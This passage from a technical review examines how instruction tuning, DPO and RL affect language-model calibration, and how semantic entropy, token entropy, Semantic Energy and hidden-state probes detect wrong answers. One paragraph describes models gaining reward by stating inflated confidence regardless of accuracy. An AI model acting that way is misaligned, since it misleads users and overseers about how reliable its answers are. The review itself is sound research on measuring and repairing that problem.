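| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 → 0.26 | 38 → 596 | 97% → 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.02 → 0.26 | 56 → 560 | 97% → 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.07 → 0.37 | 104 → 2,061 | 96% → 77% |

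Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. If a system accepted every answer with confidence above 0.95, nearly all the accepted answers would have been right with a base model, but about a quarter would have been wrong with three of the tuned models. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in each pair, whereas it rose on MMLU. Part of the increase in ECE therefore comes from additional wrong answers rather than higher confidence.

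The chat template seems to matter more here than on MMLU. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the extra confident errors to changes in the models' weights, but their counts suggest that the template accounts for much of the increase. When they gave tuned models the same bare prompts as base models, about half of the increase remained for Mistral-7B, a third for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Llama-3-8B. The counts are rough, since tuned Qwen3-8B made 1,768 confident errors in one experiment and 924 in another.

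### Whether confidence still ranks answers after tuning

The same counts show that tuned models' probabilities still carry information. For tuned Llama-3.1-8B, 49% of right answers reached 0.95, compared with 5% of wrong ones. A detector that checked only whether an answer reached this cutoff would have an AUROC of

(1 + 0.49 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.72

with ties counted as half. For the five tuned models, this figure runs from 0.67 to 0.77, and the full probabilities would probably rank answers better than a single cutoff does.

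An instruction-tuned model's confidence can be poorly calibrated and still help distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. *Know When You're Wrong* reports AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for five tuned models that judged their own TriviaQA answers, although their ECEs were between 0.18 and 0.41. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) covers 14 chat models on multiple-choice questions. The probability of the chosen option predicted correctness better than chance in 99 of 100 tests for the ten most accurate models, but in only 20 of 40 for the other four. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest accuracy and an average AUROC of 0.86.

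These figures describe tuned models only, so they show that confidence remains usable after tuning but not how much tuning harms ranking. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama-2-70B before and after tuning and found that the tuned version's probabilities were generally worse in both calibration and selective accuracy. Selective accuracy is a system's accuracy when it answers only its most confident questions, averaged over every possible cutoff. It depends on the overall share of correct answers as well as on ranking.

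The main experiment compared two confidence scores in five tuned models. The first was the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common answer, used because most of the companies did not provide the models' probabilities. The second was the probability that the model stated with its best guess.

| TriviaQA | ECE, sampled | ECE, stated | Selective accuracy, sampled | Selective accuracy, stated |
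|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated in all five models, but selective accuracy improved in only two. The two methods can produce different answers, so a change in accuracy may explain part of the losses. Even so, the results give no reason to expect stated confidence to generally be the better detector.

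Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment seems to contradict this result, since stated percentages had the highest ECE of the three methods. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Tian and colleagues asked about each model's best guess, while the later study asked about every option, three-quarters of which were wrong. A model that nearly always states 90% looks reasonably calibrated on the first task but badly calibrated on the second. The models also differed, and the oldest open one, Llama-2-70B-Chat, had already given mixed results in 2023.

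Developers could settle some of these questions for current commercial models by publishing calibration results, but they rarely do. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Which stage of training does the damage

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three related Mistral models and found that the damage to calibration occurred at the preference stage. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found nearly the opposite with LLaMA-7B. Supervised tuning generally made calibration worse, and adding RLHF did no significant further harm. They measured calibration on ordinary text, on the first token of names in Wikipedia passages, and on MMLU.

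The training recipes probably explain much of this disagreement. Zhu and colleagues found that calibration suffered most after tuning on Alpaca, a set of requests and replies that an OpenAI model generated from 175 seed tasks. Cross-entropy favors calibration only on questions like those in the training data, so training on narrow data does little to keep a model calibrated on other questions. Calibration also got worse with the second and third passes through the data. After one pass through OpenAssistant, a more varied set that volunteers wrote, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than before tuning, though its calibration got worse later.

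Their RLHF stage was also a mild test. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and which had already limited the damage in their supervised experiments. It also started from the Alpaca-tuned model, which was already poorly calibrated. The result shows that light RLHF need not make such a model worse, but heavier preference training may still do so.

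Later work supports the view that the tuning data affects calibration. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) tuned the same Llama3-8B base model separately on three supervised datasets. The model's ECE on MMLU was 0.113 after Alpaca, 0.050 after a Tulu 3 mixture and 0.038 after OpenHermes.

The training objective also affects calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on identical data with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning improved calibration, while the other two made confidence less reliable. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), GRPO produced models about 3% more accurate than supervised fine-tuning did, but most of their confidence scores stayed close to 1. *Decoupling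 Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during GRPO training.

Supervised tuning can therefore harm calibration, mainly when the data is narrow or the model trains on it too many times, and preference and reward training can harm it even when the data is suitable.

### Why preference training raises confidence

In RLHF, some of the pressure toward overconfidence comes from the reward model. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models on pairs of responses with high and low confidence scores attached, including some pairs that were otherwise identical. Every reward model tested tended to favor high confidence, to varying degrees. A language model trained against such a reward model can get a higher reward by stating higher confidence, whether or not its answers improve. This explains stated overconfidence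 more directly than it explains high token probabilities.

For token probabilities, the likelier cause is that training concentrates probability on the preferred answers. DPO shows how this happens. Let r be a reply's probability under the model in training divided by its probability before DPO began. The loss for one pair of replies is

ln(1 + (r of the rejected reply ÷ r of the preferred reply)^β)

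where β is a setting that the developer chooses. With β = 1, the loss is about 0.095 when the preferred reply has gained ten times as much as the rejected one, and about 0.010 when it has gained a hundred times as much. If the data always favors the same reply, the loss keeps falling however large the gap becomes. By contrast, cross-entropy stops rewarding higher confidence once confidence matches accuracy.

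### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to improve calibration is to rescale the model's probabilities without changing the model. Kadavath and colleagues tried this on an RLHF model that appeared very poorly calibrated. A single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three evaluations. That temperature changes probabilities of 0.98 for "true" and 0.02 for "false" to 0.83 and 0.17. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that a single temperature could not fix.

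Results from later chat models partly support that warning. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared a single temperature with a small added network that sets a temperature for each token. They fitted both on general instruction data, in which few tokens carry the facts that matter.

| ECE on TriviaQA | No repair | One temperature | Temperature per token |
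|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |

Temperature scaling can't improve the ranking of P(True) scores, because it preserves their order when there are only two labels. With more than two options, it can change the order and make the ranking better or worse. Suppose a model splits one question 0.6 to 0.4 between two options, and another 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 among four. At a temperature of 2.5, the top probabilities become 0.54 and 0.42, which reverses their order.

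Using a separate temperature for each token allows even more reordering of answers by confidence, but the new order may be worse. For Llama-2-13B-Chat on TriviaQA, a single temperature and the adaptive method gave almost the same ECE, but the Brier score was 0.185 with the single temperature and 0.200 with the adaptive method. Accuracy was identical, so the worse Brier score suggests that the adaptive method separated right from wrong answers less well.

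### Label smoothing and limits on preference training

Other fixes change how the model is trained. In ordinary supervised tuning, the target probability of the next token in an example is 1. Label smoothing at a rate of 0.1 lowers the target to about 0.9 and spreads the rest over the whole vocabulary, which discourages extreme confidence.

In Huang, Lu and Zeng's experiments with the Tulu 3 mixture, smoothing cut ECE on MMLU from 0.096 to 0.028 for Mistral-7B, from 0.050 to 0.012 for Llama3-8B and from 0.341 to 0.020 for Gemma2-2B. Accuracy changed by half a point or less. The benefit was much smaller for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The researchers argue this is because small models with large vocabularies have less capacity to concentrate their probabilities, so they have less overconfidence to remove.

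*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to dozens of languages. Tuning on data from widely used languages also raised the models' confidence in languages such as Yoruba, where accuracy did not improve. Smoothing lowered average ECE for every combination of model and dataset, sometimes only slightly. Tuning without smoothing did not always worsen calibration, however. On one of the two multilingual benchmarks, it lowered Mistral-7B's ECE from 0.150 to about 0.13.

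*The Alignment Paradox* proposes a fix for DPO that limits how far the gap between preferred and rejected replies can grow, adjusting the limit based on the model's uncertainty. In Mistral-7B, the fix cut confident errors by up to 35% relative to standard DPO.

None of these results shows that confidence is better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. The smoothing studies measured accuracy and calibration error, which can both look good if confidence drops on every answer. The number of errors with confidence above 0.95 can fall for the same reason.

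### Training on right and wrong answers

Repairs are more likely to improve the ranking if they give the model new information about which of its answers are right. In the clearest example, *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie and colleagues took Qwen3-4B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, and added a supervised stage that included practice in judging answers. Average AUROC over seven tasks rose from 0.806 to 0.879, and ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar questions.

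Reinforcement learning can also reward accurate confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, to state a confidence q beside each answer. The reward combines correctness with a penalty for inaccurate confidence. With a squared penalty, it is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best choice is q = p, which gives an average reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

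An unbounded logarithmic penalty can break this incentive. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average, even with a stated confidence of 30%. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested several reward schemes on three models, including Qwen 2.5 3B and a small Gemma 4 model. Schemes designed to penalize overconfidence more heavily made the models less overconfident, with one exception that the researchers attribute to badly formatted replies.

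Better rewards don't guarantee useful confidence scores. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that even after calibration training, models mostly stated the same few confidence values for right and wrong answers to coding problems. These ties keep AUROC low. The paper's proposed method trains a numerical confidence output directly instead of sampling the number as text. It had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared on math and code.

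*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses the same clustering at an earlier stage. A model that almost always states the same confidence rarely tries other values, so reinforcement learning has few alternatives to reward. The paper therefore first uses supervised training to teach the model to state a wide range of values, with targets based on how often its own sampled attempts succeed. Across 16 benchmarks, this improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers.

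How well confidence indicates a correct answer can also change during the reasoning. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that in models trained with reinforcement learning, confidence became informative only after the reasoning had committed to one path. In models trained by on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's output, confidence was useful early but could later be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. For the models trained with reinforcement learning, choosing among several sampled answers using only confidence from the reliable part of the reasoning scored 6.1 points higher than a majority vote.

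Much of this work on reasoning models uses math and code, where a program can grade answers and the model can check its steps. Recalling an obscure person's birthday involves no steps to check, so training on math problems may not teach a model when to doubt such an answer.

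## Experiments that ask the same question several times

Resampling methods collect several answers to the same question from a model and score how much they disagree. If three attempts to date an event produce 1998, 1999 and 2001, a checker can tell that at least two are wrong without knowing the right year. These methods can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, so their usefulness depends on what proportion of its errors vary between attempts. Instruction tuning can change that proportion by making a model's answers less varied.

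### How semantic entropy works

The best-known resampling method is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues compute in three steps.

1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1, changing only the random seed.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. The software compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if it finds no match.
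3. Calculate the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × ln P(group)

Suppose six answers say 1998, three say 1999 and one says 2001. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

where the nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten answers say 1998, there is one group with probability 1, and the entropy is 0. Ten answers with ten different meanings give the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30. Plain entropy, which skips the grouping step, treats "1998" and "It launched in 1998" as different answers and can be high even when the model always means the same year.

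This example uses the discrete version of the method, which only counts the answers in each group. It needs no token probabilities, so it works with commercial models that return only text. The standard version weights each answer by its length-normalized probability. If the ten answers are all worded differently, and their probabilities are 0.8 for each 1998 answer, 0.6 for each 1999 answer and 0.4 for the 2001 answer, the group totals are 4.8, 1.8 and 0.4. Dividing each total by their sum gives probabilities of 0.69, 0.26 and 0.06, and the entropy falls to 0.77. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly.

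The score applies to the question, not to any one answer. In the example, a user who sees "1998" would get the same warning as one who sees "2001". To test the method, the researchers generated one more answer at a temperature of 0.1, treated it as the model's actual reply, and checked whether the entropy predicted an error in it.

Both versions also need a second model to judge meaning. The software makes nine comparisons if all ten answers agree and 45 if they all differ, and it runs each comparison in two directions. Even ten samples can miss real uncertainty, because a model that gives one answer 90% of the time will give it ten times in a row in about 35% of trials.

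### Results on sentence-length answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. They used 400 test questions from each of five sets: TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and SVAMP (elementary math problems). This gave 30 combinations of model and question set.

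| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with up to 20 marked examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Plain entropy | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

One success shows the kind of error the method is designed to find. Llama 2 Chat 70B's answer to a question about the function of the STARD10 protein was that it regulates a cell-growth pathway. Other sampled answers were that the protein shapes the cell's internal skeleton, or that it blocks an enzyme involved in forming sex cells. The reference answer is that it transfers lipids.

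AUROCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.81 across model families and sizes. The method still worked on the Llama 2 Chat models, which Meta trained with RLHF, so preference training does not always remove the signal. The AUROCs include every wrong answer, even errors the model repeats consistently, so the researchers regard them as a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors.

However, the answers in these experiments were longer than many short answers. The models were prompted for "a single brief but complete sentence", and their replies averaged 96 characters. The averages above exclude the supplementary experiments, in which the models were prompted for answers as concise as possible and scored by word overlap with the reference answer. Semantic entropy probably has a smaller advantage over plain entropy for such concise answers, because there are fewer ways to write a year than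 to write a sentence containing it.

### Grouping errors and the extension to biographies

Even simple answers can be hard to group. Asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 Chat 70B answered 1998 in some samples and 1 October 1998, the reference answer, in others. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the software put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged the model's answer, which plain entropy did not flag. An even split between the two groups gives a score of 0.69 nats, the same as an even split between yes and no on a yes-or-no question.

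Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule when they extended the method to biographies. Resampling a whole paragraph would not work, because one version might describe a person's family and the next their career. Instead, they had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, split them into 150 factual claims, and write six questions for each claim that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. A claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its six questions, with the original claim included among the answers.

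The researchers marked 45 of the 150 claims as wrong. Semantic entropy ranked the claims better than either asking GPT-4 whether each was likely to be true or using a version of P(True), but it required 2,700 new answers. The main source of error was that the generated questions sometimes did not address the main point of the claim.

For the biographies, two answers counted as equivalent if at least one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule would group "1998" with "1 October 1998", but the groups can depend on the order of the answers. If "1998" comes first, "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998" can both join its group, even though they contradict each other. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "3 May 1998" starts a new group.

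*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) avoids this problem by letting an answer belong partly to several groups. Li and Du score the similarity of each pair of answers by taking the geometric mean of an entailment score and the similarity of the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. For example, scores of 0.4 and 0.9 give √(0.4 × 0.9), or 0.6. They report more stable estimates than when each answer belongs to only one group, particularly with few samples or unreliable judgments of meaning.

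### When tuned models give the same answer every time

Better grouping cannot help if all the sampled answers mean the same thing. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often this happens by sampling ten answers at temperature 1 to each of the 790 questions in TruthfulQA. The main experiment grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group.

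Semantic entropy is 0 for all of these questions, whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions.

Token entropy measures how evenly a model divides its probability among possible next tokens. Liu averaged it over the steps of a single greedy answer, so the method needed no extra samples. Token entropy can also reveal differences that ten samples miss. Suppose a model gives its preferred one-token answer a probability of 0.98 on one question and 0.90 on another, with the remaining probability on one other token. Ten samples may agree on both questions, making semantic entropy 0 for both, but token entropy is 0.10 for the first and 0.33 for the second.

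The results for TruthfulQA as a whole were weak for every method.

| Method | AUROC | Extra answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.599 | 0 |
| Similarity of the greedy answer to five samples | 0.588 | 5 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by character pairs | 0.548 | 10 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by embeddings | 0.542 | 10 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by an entailment model (200 questions) | 0.511 | 10 |
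| P(True) | 0.427 | 0 |

The similarity method also relies on resampling, and its result did not differ significantly from that of token entropy. It measures similarity on a continuous scale, so the samples may contain some of the information that semantic entropy misses, which could be lost when semantic entropy groups the answers.

Token entropy is also an unreliable fallback. In half of the 24 TruthfulQA categories that Liu analyzed, its cross-validated AUROC was 0.658, but in the other half it was 0.395, meaning that right answers tended to look more suspect than wrong ones. It did better on GSM8K math problems, with an AUROC of 0.724, but answer length alone reached 0.849 there, and adding token entropy barely improved on that.

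### Comparisons of base and tuned models

Liu compared related models on the first 200 TruthfulQA questions to find out whether tuning causes the agreement. Liu used character pairs to group the answers.

| Model family and stages | Questions with one group | Average groups in ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B: base → tuned | 1.0% → 28.5% | 9.3 → 3.6 |
| Zephyr 7B: base → supervised → DPO | 0.0% → 1.5% → 4.0% | 9.3 → 8.6 → 8.0 |
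| Tulu 3 8B: base → supervised → DPO and reinforcement learning | 0.0% → 0.0% → 0.5% | 9.5 → 9.0 → 9.3 |

Two other tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, had rates of 5.5% and 1.0%, so the effect of tuning varies widely between models. For Tulu 3, 0.5% corresponds to one question.

Liu concludes that DPO causes most of the collapse. The Zephyr results partly support this, and they fit the finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that DPO damaged calibration in the same model family. But supervised tuning and DPO each removed about 0.6 of a group on average, and in Tulu 3 the average number of groups rose after the preference stage. Qwen3-14B showed by far the largest effect, but its developers have not released a version with only supervised tuning, so the stage responsible is unknown.

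### How much the rate depends on the measurement

The share of questions with all ten answers in one group depends heavily on how a group is defined. On all 790 questions, it was 40% with character pairs and 79% with embeddings. On the 200-question subset, it was 28.5% with character pairs but only 6% to 9% with an entailment model, the kind of judge semantic entropy was designed for, depending on the model's size.

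This also affects the comparison between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct's rate was 1.0% with character pairs, but 78% and 92% with two embedding models on 50 questions. It may often have expressed the same meaning in different words, and base models may have done the same, so their nine groups in ten answers do not necessarily represent nine different meanings.

Liu treats the high rates from both embedding models as confirmation of the result. Both models produced one group for most questions, but the correlation between their group counts across questions was only 0.03. The two models therefore gave different results for how the number of groups varies from question to question, and a detector depends on that variation.

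Other choices in the experiment matter too.

- **Length.** The main experiment cut answers off at 40 tokens. On 50 questions, Qwen3-14B's rate fell from 32% with that limit to 10% at 100 tokens and 8% at 200. Longer answers have more room for differences in wording, so part of this fall is probably mechanical. The 40-token answers averaged 27 words, which suggests that many were the beginnings of longer replies rather than complete short answers.
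- **Labels.** Llama-3.2-3B judged which answers were right. It agreed with labels based on TruthfulQA's reference answers in 77% of 175 clear cases, with a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Random labeling errors pull AUROC toward 0.5. If 23% of the labels were wrong at random and the answers were evenly divided between right and wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.79 would appear to score about 0.66. The share of questions with one group does not depend on these labels.
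- **Choice of grouping.** With embeddings and a different set of 200 answers to score, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.609, about the same as token entropy on the full set. The ranking of the two methods is therefore not secure.

### Where the variety goes

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked output variety through each training stage of Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models. They drew 16 outputs per prompt at temperature 0.6 on 15 tasks, including math, summaries and creative writing, and measured the average distance between the outputs' embeddings. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

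| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning model) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think model's loss of variety happened during supervised tuning, which used reasoning written by only two other models. Training on broader data restored some variety in the Instruct model, which left more for DPO to remove. One training method is therefore probably not always the cause. Turning off the Think model's written reasoning did not restore its variety, so the loss is in the model's weights, not in the format of its replies.

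Less variety is not always a problem for error detection, since a model that learns the right answer should give it consistently. On the math tasks, Karouzos and colleagues found that about 60% of Olmo 3's loss of variety remained when they compared only correct outputs, and the rest came from the removal of wrong ones. Less variety is harmful when a model settles on a wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, the most common of 16 answers was less accurate than the single greedy answer for every model tested.

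Preference training can produce this harmful case if people prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had marked as equally correct. Raters tended to find the response that a base model considered more probable more helpful. The researchers showed that if several replies are equally useful, training on such preferences changes their probabilities to

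new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

α is the strength of the preference for typical text, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

The analysis concerns tasks with many good replies, such as writing jokes, but it may also apply to facts that raters can't check. Suppose a base model assigns 1998, 1999 and 2001 probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and raters consider the three years equally good. With γ = 5, the probability of 1998 rises to 0.97. The chance that ten samples all give 1998 rises from under 1% to about 73%, although the training added no information about the date.

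### Why the two main studies disagree

Semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments and about 0.55 or less in most of Liu's. The type of error probably explains much of the difference. Let w be the share of wrong answers for which all the samples agree. Each of these answers has an entropy of 0, so it can at best tie with a right answer and earn half a point. Even if the method handles every other wrong answer perfectly,

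AUROC ≤ (1 − w) + w/2 = 1 − w/2

A mean AUROC of 0.79 implies that, on average, the samples agreed on no more than 42% of wrong answers. If they agreed on 80%, the AUROC could not exceed 0.60. The percentage is likely to be high on TruthfulQA because its questions involve common misconceptions.

Other results on TruthfulQA support this explanation. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on this dataset, using five samples and an entailment model. The average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, so wrong answers varied only slightly more. Liu also tested SINdex, a related method that groups answers by embeddings, and it had an AUROC of 0.451 on TruthfulQA. Its developers had reported AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.94 on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SQuAD with Llama 2 and Mistral models.

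Results depend on the model as well as the questions. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured semantic entropy on TriviaQA with two newer models. Its AUROC was 0.70 for Qwen3-8B and 0.75 for Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B. Both figures are below the 2024 average but well above most of the TruthfulQA results. Differences in grouping and grading could account for part of the gap.

The effect of the training recipe is harder to separate from these factors. Semantic entropy remained useful in Llama 2 Chat after RLHF. Tulu 3 kept nearly all of its answer variety by Liu's main measure, while Qwen3-14B lost much of its own. Testing one pair of base and tuned models on both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA with the same grouping method would show how much of the difference comes from tuning, but none of these experiments did this.

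On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions from Google searches, Liu found that embeddings put all ten of Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers in one group for 58% of questions. This high agreement is inconclusive because those questions included ones like "What language does Cuba speak?", to which a reliable model should give the same answer every time.

### Semantic Energy

Ma and colleagues designed Semantic Energy for questions on which all the samples agree. It uses logits, the raw scores a model assigns to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits. Two tokens with logits of 20 and 16 have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and so do two tokens with logits of 12 and 8. Semantic entropy and token entropy therefore treat the two cases identically.

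Semantic Energy keeps the overall level of the logits. For each sampled answer, it averages the logits of the chosen tokens and reverses the sign. It then adds up the results for all the answers in a group and divides by the total number of samples. If all ten answers agree and their tokens have an average logit of 20, the energy is −20. If the average is 12, the energy is −12, which indicates a less reliable answer. The method is based on the idea that logits tend to be higher on material that resembles the training data.

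| Model and questions | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Semantic Energy, AUROC | Accuracy when all samples agree | Semantic Energy when all samples agree, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 56% | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 75% | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 77% | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 86% | 0.658 |

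The accuracy column shows that stable errors are common outside TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA, a quarter of Qwen3-8B's answers were wrong even when all its samples agreed. Semantic entropy has an AUROC of 0.5 on these questions. Semantic Energy did better in all four tests but still ranked many wrong answers above right ones.

The method needs several samples as well as the logits, so it doesn't work with models that return only text. Its theoretical basis is also uncertain. Ma and colleagues point out that the usual training loss does not fix the scale of the logits, so the logits' connection with reliability is a side effect of how developers initialize and regularize models. This connection may therefore differ between models.

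Liu suggests that token entropy, computed from a single answer, can serve much the same purpose as Semantic Energy. On questions whose sampled answers all fell into one group, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.603, close to the lower results for Semantic Energy. But the models and questions were different, and Liu did not compare the two methods directly.

### Restoring variety

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get more varied samples, but it has little effect when one answer already has a high probability. If there are only two possible answers and one has a probability of 0.98 at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 1.5 lowers that probability to 0.93. In Liu's test with 50 questions and five samples per question, all five samples fell into one group for 62% of questions at a temperature of 0.3, 42% at 1 and still 38% at 1.5.

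Another approach is to ask for several answers in one call. A Verbalized Sampling prompt might request five responses and a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues found that this recovered about 67% of the base model's variety in creative writing. It also takes fewer calls to the model, though quality drops if the prompt asks for too many responses.

For error detection, such a list differs from five independent samples. A model that must give five answers to "What is the capital of France?" has to include wrong ones, even if it can give the right one. Counting the different answers would make the model look uncertain about every question, so a detector would have to rely on the stated probabilities, which tuned models often overstate. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the method preserved factual accuracy, but not whether it helped identify wrong answers.

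The extra instruction may be unnecessary even for variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as or worse than a prompt that simply asked for all possible answers. On simple questions with up to 50 answers from GPT-4o, coverage was 84% with Verbalized Sampling and 90% with the plain request.

Developers can also try to preserve variety during training. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using supervised examples from more sources. *PRISM* (2026) trains models to produce more varied samples on demand, to help them explore different solutions in math and code. Users of a finished commercial model cannot apply such training, and a model that gives more varied solutions to math problems may not vary its wrong answers to factual questions.

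Liu recommends measuring how often ten samples form one group before relying on resampling, and treating the method as unreliable if the rate exceeds 5%. The result of this test depends too much on the grouping method, since Mistral-7B-Instruct would pass with character pairs and fail with embeddings. The error rate among answers on which all samples agree is more informative. Measuring it requires questions with known answers, preferably similar to those users will ask.

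## Experiments that read the model's internal states

Resampling can't detect a wrong answer that the model repeats every time. The model's internal states may still differ between right and wrong answers, and researchers look for such differences with probes, which are small classifiers trained on those states. A reliable probe would be especially useful for the errors that no rewording corrected in Kim and colleagues' tests.

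### How to build a probe

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state (also called an activation), a list of numbers that the next layer uses. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has 28 layers, and each hidden state contains 2,048 numbers.

Building a probe takes four steps.

1. Collect the model's answers to a set of questions and label each answer right or wrong.
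2. For each answer, save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token.
3. Fit a logistic classifier that predicts the labels from the hidden states.
4. Test the classifier on questions that played no part in the fitting.

The classifier multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

P(wrong) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

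Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. For example, if a hidden state had only three numbers, (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), with weights of (0.8, −0.4, 0.2) and a constant of −1.0, the total would be 1.1 and the probability of an error would be 0.75.

An even simpler rule can work about as well. *The Confidence Manifold* averages the hidden states of right answers and of wrong answers, then checks which average a new answer's hidden state is closer to. With the hidden states compressed to a few dimensions, this rule came within 0.02 AUROC of a trained probe. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 25 labeled examples were enough to reach about 90% of the full dataset's AUROC.

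Once trained, a probe needs only one answer from the model and a short calculation. But it requires access to the hidden states, which in practice means an open model or the cooperation of the company running a closed one. It also usually has to be trained separately for each model. In *The Confidence Manifold*, a probe trained on GPT-2 had an AUROC of 0.59 on GPT-2 Medium, and one trained on GPT-2 Medium did no better than guessing on GPT-2.

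### The tokens that hold the answer

The choice of token matters a great deal when a model gives a short answer inside a longer reply. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Connecticut and replies, "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city..." The answer token is "Hartford", because replacing it with "Boston" would make the reply wrong, while replacing "iconic" with "historic" would not.

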